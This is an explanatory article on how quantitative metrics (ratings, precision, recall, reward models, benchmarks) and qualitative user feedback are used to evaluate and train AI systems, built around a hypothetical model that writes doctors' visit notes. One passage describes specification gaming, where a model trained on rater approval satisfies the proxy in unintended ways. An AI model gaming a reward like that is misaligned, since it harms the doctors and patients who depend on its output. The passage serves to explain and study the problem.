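# Quantitative metrics and qualitative user feedback in evaluating and training AI systems

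## Judging an AI system and training it: the background

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems collect two kinds of evidence about how well a system works. A quantitative measure is a result expressed as a count, score or order, such as the share of questions a system answers correctly, a star rating or a ranking of several chatbots. Qualitative feedback is what people say, write or show about a system in their own terms, before anyone has reduced it to categories or numbers. Researchers in machine learning (ML), the field that builds systems by fitting them to data, rely mostly on quantitative measures. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computing systems and designs systems for them, also collect qualitative feedback, for example in interviews. The two kinds of evidence sometimes disagree, and numbers are much easier to use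 in training a model than remarks are.

In a hypothetical case, a language model (a system that produces text) writes the note of a patient's visit to a doctor from a transcript of their conversation. The doctor gives the note three stars out of five and comments, "It has everything, but the one thing I must do tomorrow is buried." The task, which is to phone the patient about a blood test, appears near the end of a long paragraph.

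The developers learn from the three stars that this doctor was neither delighted nor appalled. They can average the rating with a thousand others, track the average from month to month and compare it with that of an older version of the model. They can't tell from the rating what to change, because a missed allergy or a clumsy sentence could have lowered it by the same two stars. They learn from the comment that the note was complete but one task was buried, which matters because the doctor uses the note to plan the next day's work. They don't learn how many other doctors would agree, or how much the buried task lowered the rating.

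### Evaluation and training

Developers use feedback to evaluate AI systems and to train them, two purposes that are easy to confuse. In evaluation, they judge whether a system is good, or better than an alternative, and then decide whether to release it, withhold it, or keep working on it. In training, they change the model itself by adjusting its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine what it produces. This requires a training signal, which is the information the training procedure uses to calculate in which direction to change the model.

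A product team can use the doctor's comment in evaluation as it stands. The team can read forty such comments in a morning, notice that several doctors complain about the same thing, and move follow-up tasks to the top of the screen. Or it can add a line to the standing instructions that the model receives with every transcript. Neither change involves training, so the model's parameters stay the same. To train the model to put urgent tasks first, developers need a signal for a great many notes, most of which no doctor has seen, because the model writes new ones during training. A computer must also be able to calculate a change to the parameters from that signal, which it can't do directly from a sentence of English.

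Another reason to keep judging a model separate from training it is that a score becomes a less trustworthy guide to the model's quality once developers train the model to raise it. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem, usually called specification gaming. Designers who cannot write down everything they want use a proxy that is easier to specify, such as the approval of human overseers, and the system comes to satisfy the proxy in ways nobody intended. For example, if the people who rate visit notes tend to reward notes that leave nothing out, training on their ratings would produce longer notes. The average rating would rise, but tomorrow's telephone call would appear further down the page.

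### How developers train a language model

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text before it. The resulting model continues text fluently, but it also reproduces the errors and prejudices of its source material and does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is the work developers do on the model after this, and it is the stage where human judgements mostly enter.

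Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. People write or select these responses for a range of requests; for the visit notes, the examples would be transcripts paired with notes written by experienced doctors. Training then raises the probability of each successive word in the example, using the same arithmetic as pre-training. Each example provides a lot of information because every word acts as a small correction. However, someone must produce the examples, and they don't show the model which features make them good. From a well-ordered note, it may pick up the order, the writer's favourite abbreviations, or both. To use the doctor's comment at this stage, somebody would have to rewrite the note with the telephone call at the top.

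The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and the procedure adjusts the model according to how good they were. Each output is rated with a single number, called a scalar reward. Suppose the model writes four drafts of the same visit note, which receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, an average of 0.5. One common scheme makes the words of the 0.9 draft more probable in future, makes the words of the 0.2 and 0.4 drafts less probable, and makes no adjustment for the 0.5 draft because its reward equals the average. Over many thousands of such rounds, the model comes to produce more of the kind of output that earns high rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitation produced, because maximising the reward alone can lead to badly written text that still scores well.

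In this simple form, the reward applies to the whole draft. If the best draft scored 0.9 because it opened with the telephone call, training makes its other sentences more probable too, whether or not they were any good. The procedure can separate the good feature from the accidental ones only over many drafts, because the good feature recurs while the accidental ones vary.

Few developers can afford to have a doctor supply these numbers for every draft. The standard solution starts with preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same request and a label marking the one a judge preferred. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on a large set of these pairs, and it then gives a scalar reward to new outputs that no person has looked at. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly. Mathematics and programming often allow a cheaper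 method, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code and returns a one or a zero, but no comparably simple program can check whether a busy doctor will find what she needs.

Each of these arrangements captures only part of the comment. Our doctor, shown two versions of the note, would pick the one with the telephone call at the top, and the label would record the choice but not the reason. Whether the reward model learns that reason depends on what else differed between the notes in each pair and how many judges shared the doctor's concern.

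### Judges that are themselves language models

Developers increasingly use an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a person. The prompt contains the original request, one or two outputs and some description of what counts as good, and the model returns a score or a choice. Developers can use the judge in evaluation, for example to mark a thousand notes overnight, or in training, where its choices become the labels on preference pairs or its scores become the reward.

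An LLM judge is fast and cheap, but its verdict depends on the criteria in the prompt and how the model interprets them. If the prompt asks only whether the note covers everything in the transcript, a competent LLM judge will correctly give the doctor's note a high mark, since the doctor also found that nothing was missing. That mark won't reflect the complaint, which was about something the prompt didn't mention.

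In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll, two researchers at the technology company Cisco Systems, make a more general case for caution. They argue that the rush to market has led teams to fall back on quick and cheap automatic evaluations. They accept that these evaluations have value, but argue that both training and evaluation still need human judgements. Their argument is about what teams ought to do, and it doesn't settle which human judgements are worth paying for, such as whether to collect another thousand star ratings or fifty comments like the doctor's.

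### The review by Shen and colleagues

People who work in both ML and HCI know that researchers in the two fields use different kinds of evidence. Shen and colleagues described this difference explicitly in the first, 2024 version of their review. They reviewed work on alignment, roughly the effort to make AI systems produce what people intend without harmful side effects, and called their approach bidirectional because they also covered how people adapt to AI. In a section on evaluation, they observed that ML researchers rely on answers they can measure, whereas HCI researchers gather a wider range of evidence from the people they study. They noted that qualitative findings are hard to use in developing a model, so the field needs methods for converting them into a form developers can use.

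They tied this to a difference in purpose. Those who evaluate AI systems mostly want to know how well a system performs against a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or human judgement, while those who run studies with human participants are more concerned with why people experience a system as they do. The review suggests, as one remedy, that ML researchers design new benchmarks around findings from HCI studies. For the visit notes, such a benchmark might test whether the most urgent task comes first.

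The reliability of this observation depends on how the team selected and categorized the papers. The researchers began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, most of them from the leading conferences in HCI, ML and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136. The team then compared titles and abstracts with six research questions and a list of criteria, and kept 411 papers. Thirteen researchers coded these, assigning them to named categories such as "rating and ranking", which is one way people express what they want from a system. Hua Shen, who led the project, coded all the papers, the other twelve each coded a share, and the team worked out the categories in repeated discussions.

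This careful work supports the counts that the review reports, for instance that far fewer papers deal with evaluation that involves people than with automatic evaluation. The passage on qualitative findings is instead an observation by Shen and colleagues, who had read several hundred papers closely. None of the six research questions covered what became of interview findings after a study ended, and no category in the coding scheme records whether such findings ever reached a model. The observation deserves to be taken seriously, but it does not measure how often qualitative evidence goes unused or what is lost as a result.

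The team excluded research on speech, games, wearable devices and accessibility, as well as NLP papers on some long-standing tasks such as translation, and kept mainly to English. The sample therefore omits much HCI research and some of the areas of NLP with the longest experience of asking people to judge text. It also ends in January 2024, before much of the work on converting comments into training signals appeared.

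Another part of the review is somewhat better supported, because the team compared techniques by field and by stage of development. Shen and colleagues found that developers training a model gather human input mostly as ratings and rankings. HCI studies of models already in use drew on more varied signals, including sketches and location. NLP researchers commonly turn the input into training datasets, while HCI researchers analyse it to understand how people behave. On this account, the doctor's star rating would probably go into a table for the engineers and the doctor's comment into a report for the designers.

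A later version of the review appeared as a position paper at NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences. The abstract of *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) lists gaps in the design of long-term interaction, the modelling of human values and mutual understanding, but does not mention the difference between the two styles of evaluation. The 2024 text is therefore the one to cite for that difference, and it would be rash to treat the difference as a main finding of the project.

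The blog post *who understands alignment anyway* (2024) offers some independent support for this, though only as opinion. It argues that HCI can help quite a bit with alignment, but that its contribution is not what much of the ML research community wants or believes it needs. The post compares this to the position of a consulting statistician, whose clients often have a different idea of the job. If that is right, better conversion methods would solve only part of the problem, because the people receiving the results must also want them.

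Both ML and HCI researchers use quantitative and qualitative methods. Shen and colleagues list the ways researchers evaluate people's work with AI, and many are quantitative: the accuracy and efficiency of a person and a system working together, logs of user behaviour, and regression analysis. The list also includes surveys and interviews on mental workload and satisfaction, but open-ended interviews are only one entry. According to the review, ML and NLP researchers take feedback in natural language as well as in numbers. An HCI researcher who read the doctor's comment might time how long twenty doctors take to find the next day's task in a note. The result, in seconds, would be as quantitative as a star rating, and it would measure the fault that the three-star rating didn't explain.

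## What accuracy, precision, recall, ratings and rankings measure

The simplest quantitative measures suit a system that answers yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are already known. Suppose the developers of the visit-note model also build a detector that compares each finished note with its transcript and flags the note if something serious, such as an allergy, seems to be missing. They test it on 1,000 notes that doctors have already checked by hand. The doctors found a serious omission in 50 of them and none in the other 950.

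Each verdict has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a flagged note that has an omission, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a flagged note that has none. A true negative is a sound note that the detector passes, and a false negative is a faulty note that it passes. In this test the detector flags 40 of the faulty notes, misses 10 and raises 60 false alarms. A confusion matrix is a table of the counts for each outcome.

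| | Detector flags the note | Detector passes the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious omission | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| No serious omission | 60 (false positives) | 890 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which here is (40 + 890) / 1,000, or 93%. Precision is the share of flagged notes that are faulty, 40 / 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of faulty notes that the detector flags, 40 / 50, or 80%. So a doctor who opens the flagged notes will find nothing wrong with 60% of them, even though 93% of the detector's verdicts are correct.

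A detector that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 95%, because it would be right about the 950 sound notes and wrong about only the 50 faulty ones. Its recall would be 0%, and its precision would be undefined, because calculating precision means dividing by the number of flags, which is zero. Sound notes outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one, so accuracy depends mostly on how a detector classifies the sound ones.

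The F1 score combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For this detector it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 53%. An ordinary average would overrate detectors whose precision and recall are far apart. A detector that flagged every note would have 100% recall and 5% precision, which average to 52.5%, but its F1 would be under 10%. F1 leaves out true negatives. If the clinic added 9,000 sound notes and the detector flagged none of them, accuracy would rise to 99.3%, but precision, recall and F1 would not change.

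The note with the buried telephone call, from which nothing was missing, would sit among the 890 true negatives.

### Thresholds and whose errors matter

Most detectors score each note for how likely it is to contain an omission, and the developers choose the score above which the detector flags a note. Lowering this threshold catches more of the faulty notes but usually flags more of the sound ones too. Suppose the developers try three thresholds on the same 1,000 notes, and the middle one is the threshold used in the case above.

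| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 25 | 10 | 96.5% | 71% | 50% | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 60 | 93.0% | 40% | 80% | 53% | 67% | 77% |
| Low | 48 | 2 | 250 | 74.8% | 16% | 96% | 28% | 48% | 81% |

F2 and F5 are versions of F-beta, which generalises F1 by giving recall a weight, β, relative to precision:

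F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The formula gives F1 when β = 1, and larger values of β give recall more weight. The high threshold scores highest on accuracy and F1, the middle one on F2, and the low one on F5. The developers cannot determine from the 1,000 notes which β to use.

They can make the choice clearer by asking how many false alarms, c, would be as bad as one missed omission. The total harm is then 25c + 10 at the high threshold, 10c + 60 at the middle one and 2c + 250 at the low one. The high threshold does the least harm if c is below about 3.3, the middle one if c is between about 3.3 and 24, and the low one if c is higher. Doctors lose time rereading sound notes because of false alarms, while patients bear the harm from missed omissions. A team that sets the threshold is therefore weighing doctors' time against harm to patients, whether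 or not anyone on the team describes it that way. Choosing the threshold with the best accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed omission as equally bad (c = 1), which few patients with an allergy would accept.

### Where precision and recall came from

Precision and recall came from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in a collection. Precision is the share of the documents a search returns that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search returns. *1949 – 1959 The dawn of computers*, a chapter of an online history, mentions a 1955 paper in which Allen Kent and his colleagues at the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio proposed "recall" and "pertinency" as measures for a search. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian at Cranfield in England, then established an experimental tradition of such measurement with a series of tests that ran from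 1958 to 1966. Cleverdon (1991) recalled that his work on a Dutch system had convinced him that a valid comparison needed controlled conditions, so that researchers could relate a system's performance to economic factors.

In 1966 Cleverdon listed six things to measure in a retrieval system: how much relevant material the collection covers, the delay before an answer, how the system presents its output, the user's effort, recall, and precision. Recall and precision later became standard measures in machine learning. The doctor's complaint concerns two other items on the list, presentation and user effort.

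Cleverdon also studied the trade-off that the three thresholds illustrate. He first proposed that recall falls as precision rises, then qualified this rule after criticism and further experiments. *On the Inverse Relationship of Recall and Precision* (Cleverdon, 1972) limits the rule to averages over many searches within a single system, where successive searches are made in order of decreasing expected precision and for the requirements stated in the question. The limit to a single system matters most for developers, because moving one detector's threshold trades misses against false alarms, but a better detector can reduce both.

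### Output that has no answer key

The doctors who checked the 1,000 notes could more or less agree on which ones had a serious omission, but not on the correct note for a visit, because a dozen good doctors would write a dozen different notes. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, say generated text is hard to evaluate partly because the possible outputs are open-ended, and their quality has several aspects and depends on the context. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, add that people expect a generative system to produce varied results even for an identical prompt, so it would be a mistake to look for a single right answer.

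The ROUGE family of measures scores an output by counting the words it shares with a reference text. If the reference is "Phone the patient tomorrow about the blood test", the note "Ring her in the morning with the lab result" means roughly the same but contains only two of the eight reference words, both of them "the". The note "Do not phone the patient tomorrow about the blood test" contains all eight, though it means the opposite. Newer measures compare meaning instead of spelling, but they still need a reference that somebody has chosen.

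A multiple-choice test can be marked against an answer key because the model picks an answer instead of writing one. The best-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers some 57 subject areas. Its 14,042 questions are at college level, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The score is accuracy, which a computer can calculate quickly and which is the same whoever runs the marking program. For the visit notes, a question might list four tasks and ask which one the doctor must do tomorrow. A model could correctly choose the telephone call every time and still put it at the end of a long paragraph when it writes the note.

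A rating is a number that a person gives to an output after reading it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, says that ratings record how much better one output is than another, which a simple choice between them does not. It also describes ratings as more subjective and noisy. People use the same scale differently, drift towards the middle of it, and respond to the order in which they see the outputs. Averages can also hide disagreement, since a mean of three stars can come from a hundred doctors who all gave three or from fifty who gave one and fifty who gave five. Some teams ask for several ratings of each note, such as completeness, order and tone. A doctor could then give a note five for completeness and two for order, as long as the form asked about order.

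Rankings order outputs without using a rating scale. Ranking m outputs produces m(m − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of four drafts yields six preference pairs. Longer lists are harder to rank, so teams often have judges identify only the best and worst few, or sort outputs into tiers without ordering those within each tier. A ranking doesn't show how much better one output is than another, or whether the top one is excellent or only the least bad. Preference pairs, the smallest possible rankings, are the most common form of human feedback for language models because they are quick to collect and easy to use in training.

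### From preference pairs to a reward model

Developers turn preference pairs into a reward model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every draft has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of a judge preferring draft A to draft B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges should choose A three times in four. A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so the model treats that output as a score and takes the strength to be exp(score), the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score, which is always positive. For drafts with scores a and b:

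P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(a) gives the second form, which shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the draft with the telephone call at the top scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.449, and the probability is 1 / 1.449, or 0.69.

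Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction is bad. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. If the doctor chose the first draft, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If she chose the other, it is −ln 0.31, about 1.17. The slope of the loss gives the direction and size of the correction. When the doctor has chosen the first draft, training raises its score and lowers the other's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. If the model had already given her choice a probability of 0.99, that figure would be only 0.01, so the pairs that the model gets wrong produce the largest corrections.

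The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. To train it, developers run both drafts of each pair through the model, calculate the loss, and adjust the parameters, repeating these steps to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs. They then use the trained model's score for a new draft as the scalar reward, or to pick the best of several drafts.

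Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding ten to every score wouldn't change the loss, and a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that a note is good. Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same scores. If 69 doctors in 100 prefer draft A to draft B, the loss for that pair is lowest when A scores 0.8 higher than B. This is true whether all hundred lean slightly towards A and choose a little inconsistently, or 69 firmly want tasks first and 31 just as firmly want the patient's history first. And if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences.

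### The argument for measurable answers

The following case for judging and training AI systems mainly by what researchers can count combines arguments from people who defend parts of it.

1. A training procedure changes a model by calculation, so it needs an objective, a quantity that it can compute and then raise or lower.
2. Researchers can't tell whether a new system is better than an old one unless both face the same test under the same scoring.
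3. Developers compare a great many versions of a model, so each judgement must be cheap and must come out the same when somebody repeats it.
4. Fields that adopted shared, scored tests made steady progress, after years in which impressive demonstrations had led to little.
5. Therefore ML researchers should rely mainly on answers that they can measure.

### Does training need feedback in the form of numbers?

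Current training methods adjust a model's parameters to reduce a loss, which is a number, but people don't have to give their feedback as numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, a doctor can supply just a rewritten note, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word of the note. A preference pair records only which of two responses a person preferred, and the Bradley-Terry formula is then used to compute a number from it.

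Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the feedback process into stages. A person reacts to what a system does, and an interface records the reaction, which might be a button press, a slider position, a gesture or a sentence. A separate step then translates the record into a form that can update a reward model. The feedback has to be numerical only after this translation. They consider pairwise comparison a very limited form of feedback and want developers to accept many more kinds.

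A star rating arrives ready to use because the user has already translated her opinion into a number. A doctor who thinks "the one thing I must do tomorrow is buried" and gives three stars does this in her head, where nobody can check how she did it. Methods that train on the words themselves also require translation, which takes effort and introduces mistakes, but developers can inspect that step.

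Training requires an objective, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) notes in passing that the measure used to evaluate a model need not be the loss used to train it. For example, a team can train a model on preference pairs and decide whether to release it after reading comments from doctors.

### What comparison requires

A good early case supports the premise about comparison. Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on machines that could read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Orr and Kang describe how Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs collected the 26 letters and ten digits from 50 people, put the 1,800 characters on punched cards, and tested other people's methods on them. One method's inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, but it got 19.6% on these characters. Highleyman then offered to mail the cards to anyone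 who would pay for copying and shipping. Another researcher trained his system on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data. Highleyman called the collection incomplete and thought a formal standard should be better designed.

Fields without a common test have the same problem. In machine learning for science and engineering, *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports comparisons with weak baselines, selective reporting and inconsistent evaluation. It also considers self-reporting flawed in general.

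Comparison needs a common procedure, but not necessarily a single number. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), a proposal for shared tests, presents each method as a profile of scores on a radar plot. One method may cope well with noisy data and another with scarce data, a difference that an average would hide. However, a profile often leaves no overall winner. If one note model omits less and another orders tasks better, a clinic must decide how much each matters, as it does when choosing β. Comments can also be compared to some extent. Twenty doctors could read the same forty notes from two models and answer the same open question about each, though turning their answers into a verdict would take further work.

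Freiesleben and Zezulka, two philosophers of science, set out what researchers can conclude from a score on a shared test. The score is the average error on a set of held-back examples. It is a fair estimate of the error to expect on new examples if the test data had no part in building the model, the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 notes, the detector's accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way. Recall depends on only the 50 faulty notes, so its margin is about 11 points, and the true figure could plausibly be 70% or 90%. Conclusions about other clinics, or about note quality in general, need further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state and support with evidence.

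For some time, comparisons between systems were more reliable than this caution would suggest. The Max Planck Institute essay recounts that models ranked on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, largely kept their order on other image collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order was the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, and the essay concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

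This result holds less well for language models. Their training text may include material close to the test, or even the test itself, so the condition that test data play no part in building the model often fails. A worse model that has seen similar questions can then beat a better one that hasn't. The essay proposes training every model on the same task-specific material just before the test. It also notes that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change which of the strong ones comes first. A single leaderboard position is poorer evidence about language models than it was about image classifiers.

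### Cheap and repeatable judgements

There are strong practical reasons to use inexpensive evaluation methods, and some of the best evidence for this comes from critics of current practice. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test how well people and AI systems work together, but accepts that recruiting people, getting ethical approval and measuring performance is far slower and more expensive than running a fixed set of questions. It also explains that human-computer interaction research has sound methods for measuring trust and mental effort, but these don't work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries because they require questionnaires, trained observers or sessions in which people think aloud.

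Judgements that are individually unreliable can still be useful together. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when human labellers are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect a single label for each item. When the aim is to rank systems, mistakes in these labels tend to cancel out over many items, provided they point in different directions. If most raters favour long notes, collecting more ratings makes the result more precise but does not correct the bias.

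A repeatable measurement can still be wrong, since a marking program that ignores the order of tasks will ignore it every time. Liao and Xiao describe a trade-off familiar from social science, in which studies in real workplaces give more realistic evidence but less control over measurement than controlled tasks do. Critics have faulted the usual ways of collecting human ratings for poor standardisation and reproducibility, and for doubtful relevance to real use. LLM judges are cheaper than human raters, but they favour their own output. A small number of human labels can be used to correct the judges' scores statistically, but according to the Max Planck Institute essay, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, the best possible correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels.

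The more often a team needs a judgement, the less each one can cost. Kulveit and colleagues propose fixed benchmarks for basic screening, substitutes for real users during design, and real participants when a system is close to deployment. They would use simulated users with some caution during design, because simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and the variety of real people. A team that tests a new version of the note model every hour can't ask a doctor each time, but it can pay forty doctors to assess the model before sending it to a hospital. Cost is therefore a reason to run many automatic checks during development, but a much weaker reason to rely on them for the few decisions that matter most.

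A related defence of thin feedback is that it loses little information. The survey of complex feedback analysed HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, scores and written comments, to see how much each kind of judgement helped recover the annotators' overall preference. The binary preferences carried most of the information, and scores and comments added only a modest amount. This finding is useful to a team that wants a general direction of improvement. But it is roughly what one would expect when the target is itself a preference, and according to the survey, comments are more informative when the aim is to locate a fault or explain a disagreement.

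### The record of shared tests

The historical premise is the most persuasive part of the argument. In the 1960s John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, did more than anyone to stop American research on machine translation and speech recognition. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM researcher who revived the work, quotes Pierce's verdict that a typical speech project had been "an experience, not an experiment". People built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and the next group learned nothing certain from them.

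Jelinek's group at IBM, which took up speech recognition in 1972, compared algorithms on fixed training and test material with a metric that a computer calculated. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and made research groups compete on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests as a neutral party. This became known as the common task method, or common task framework. (The word benchmark already had a related use, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts: buyers ran a benchmark program on several computers to decide which one to purchase.)

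Some researchers complained that the constant testing was like going back to kindergarten. But the method let newcomers join easily and gave funders proof of gradual progress. Liberman mainly argues that it let a great many small improvements accumulate over decades, until speech recognition and machine translation worked well enough for many uses without any great breakthrough. This is a plausible account of why scores matter, because nobody can see an improvement of half a percentage point by reading a few sample outputs, and researchers can't build on gains they can't detect. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories eventually tested their systems every hour, and some joined the programme without DARPA money.

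In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) argues that a challenge with a public dataset, a metric and a leaderboard reduces a research contribution essentially to a single number, which others can reproduce and try to beat. He believes that ML could not have advanced as it did within a decade without such challenges, and that if deep learning had not come along, some other technique could have taken its place. Protein structure prediction, an example from outside computing, has had a shared challenge since 1994. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that far outperformed earlier methods on it.

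Donoho presents this as his opinion, and it is hard to test against the history. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, by his own account, and companies spent billions on salaries and machines. No comparable ML field had the money and the computers but lacked leaderboards. He also credits progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and challenges, rather than to scores alone, and he warns that a contest without shared code can reward random adjustments that teach nobody anything. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the common task method as a guard against error, but notes that communities which adopt it can end up focusing solely on optimisation.

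The Netflix Prize produced more accurate predictions but barely improved Netflix's product. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in how accurately its system predicted customers' star ratings. It released 100 million ratings, and more than 50,000 people took part. A team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang report that Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. By then the company had also moved into streaming, where it could see what people watched, paused and finished, so predicting their star ratings mattered less.

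The conclusion follows from these premises only if what researchers can measure is also close enough to the qualities people want. In speech recognition this was nearly true from the start, since a transcript with fewer wrong words is better for almost any purpose. For visit notes, somebody has to show that the measures are close enough. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure.

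## What qualitative feedback is and how it is gathered

Researchers have to learn what doctors want from a visit note before they can judge whether a measure comes close to it, and they usually do this by collecting qualitative feedback. Feedback is qualitative when people give it in their own terms. Unlike a rating form, which fixes the possible answers beforehand, a comment can mention something the form's designers never considered, such as where in the note a task appears.

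Qualitative feedback can include objective claims. For example, anyone can check the doctor's comment that the telephone call comes near the end of a long paragraph by opening the note. A star rating is quantitative, even though it is thoroughly subjective. A log of how long each doctor keeps a note open, or how often she scrolls back up, is also quantitative because it records human behaviour as times and counts. A fluent paragraph of criticism from an LLM judge isn't qualitative feedback, because it doesn't come from anyone who uses the note.

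Qualitative feedback can be evidence if it is gathered systematically, though people in ML sometimes dismiss it as anecdote. An anecdote is a story that reached the developers by chance, often second-hand, with no record of who else they might have heard from. If a salesperson remembers the doctor's remark and repeats it at a meeting, it is an anecdote. The same remark becomes part of a body of evidence if a researcher chooses twenty doctors from different kinds of clinic, records what each says about the same notes, and looks for doctors who contradict the findings so far. Other people can then examine how the researcher got it. An anecdote may still be true, so a sensible team would check the note it refers to.

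### Preference, satisfaction, need and value

"What users want" can mean at least four different things, and a team that asks about one can easily draw a conclusion about another.

A preference is a choice among options, such as the doctor's choice of a note with the telephone call at the top. It only ranks the options against each other, so the one she prefers may still be bad.

Satisfaction is how content she is with what she received compared with what she expected, and her three-star rating expresses it. If her previous software had produced gibberish, she might have given the same note five stars.

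A need is something a user must have to do her work, whether or not she is aware of it. For example, she may need to find tomorrow's task before tomorrow. A user can be satisfied even when her needs are not met. A doctor may be delighted with a note that omits an allergy because she doesn't know the allergy is missing.

A value is something she considers important beyond this note, for example that patients shouldn't wait for worrying results, or that a doctor rather than software should decide what is urgent. Those two values could conflict here. A model that sorts tasks by urgency would help her reach the patient sooner, but she might still object that the sorting is her job.

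Her comment is mostly about a need, since she mentions something she *must* do. It also implies a preference and some dissatisfaction. It shows very little about her values, so a researcher would have to ask about them.

### Ways of collecting it

In a think-aloud session, a person says what she is thinking as she uses a system, and the researcher says little except to ask her to keep talking. A doctor reading the note might say that she has seen the history and the medication, remembers promising to call someone, and is scrolling back up to look for that promise. The researcher learns exactly where she got lost, which she may have forgotten ten minutes later. However, talking slows people down and changes how they read, and a doctor can't reasonably do it in front of a patient.

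Interviews are better for learning about people's reasons and circumstances. Most HCI interviewers bring a list of topics but depart from it when an answer is interesting. If an interviewer asked why the order matters, the doctor might explain that she reads yesterday's notes at seven in the morning, standing up, with four minutes before her first patient. A team that had imagined her at a desk would not have known this. But interviewers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and people often describe how their work is supposed to go rather than how it goes.

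A researcher who observes people at work can notice things they wouldn't think to mention. Suppose the doctor copies every follow-up call onto a sticky note and puts it on her monitor. She has done this for years and no longer sees it as a problem with the software, so she might not bring it up in an interview. But observation takes a lot of time, hospitals are cautious about letting strangers watch consultations, and people tend to behave better when someone is watching.

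To study events that are rare or develop slowly, researchers ask participants to keep a diary for several days or weeks, writing a short entry whenever something relevant happens. A doctor might write on the first day that the notes are wonderful and on the ninth that she missed a call. Entries usually get shorter as the weeks pass, and participants skip the busiest days, which may be the most informative.

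Open-ended survey questions are the cheapest method and reach the most people. The doctor's comment is a typical response. She wrote one sentence in a hurry under a star rating, and nobody was there to ask whether she found the task in time.

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, is a way of organising a whole design project and can draw on any of these methods. Designers identify the people a system affects, including those who never use it, find out what matters to them, and check each technical decision against it. For the visit notes, they would include the patient as well as the doctors, because she is waiting for the telephone call even though she doesn't read the note.

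### Face checks in parked cars

*Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* (Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what qualitative methods can find. Uber used a face-verification system, built on Microsoft services, to check that the person driving was the registered driver. Anyone evaluating it would think to measure how often it rejects the right person, and for which groups. This mattered because the system had wrongly deactivated transgender drivers' accounts. By 2021, Uber had introduced a way for them to update their photographs beforehand.

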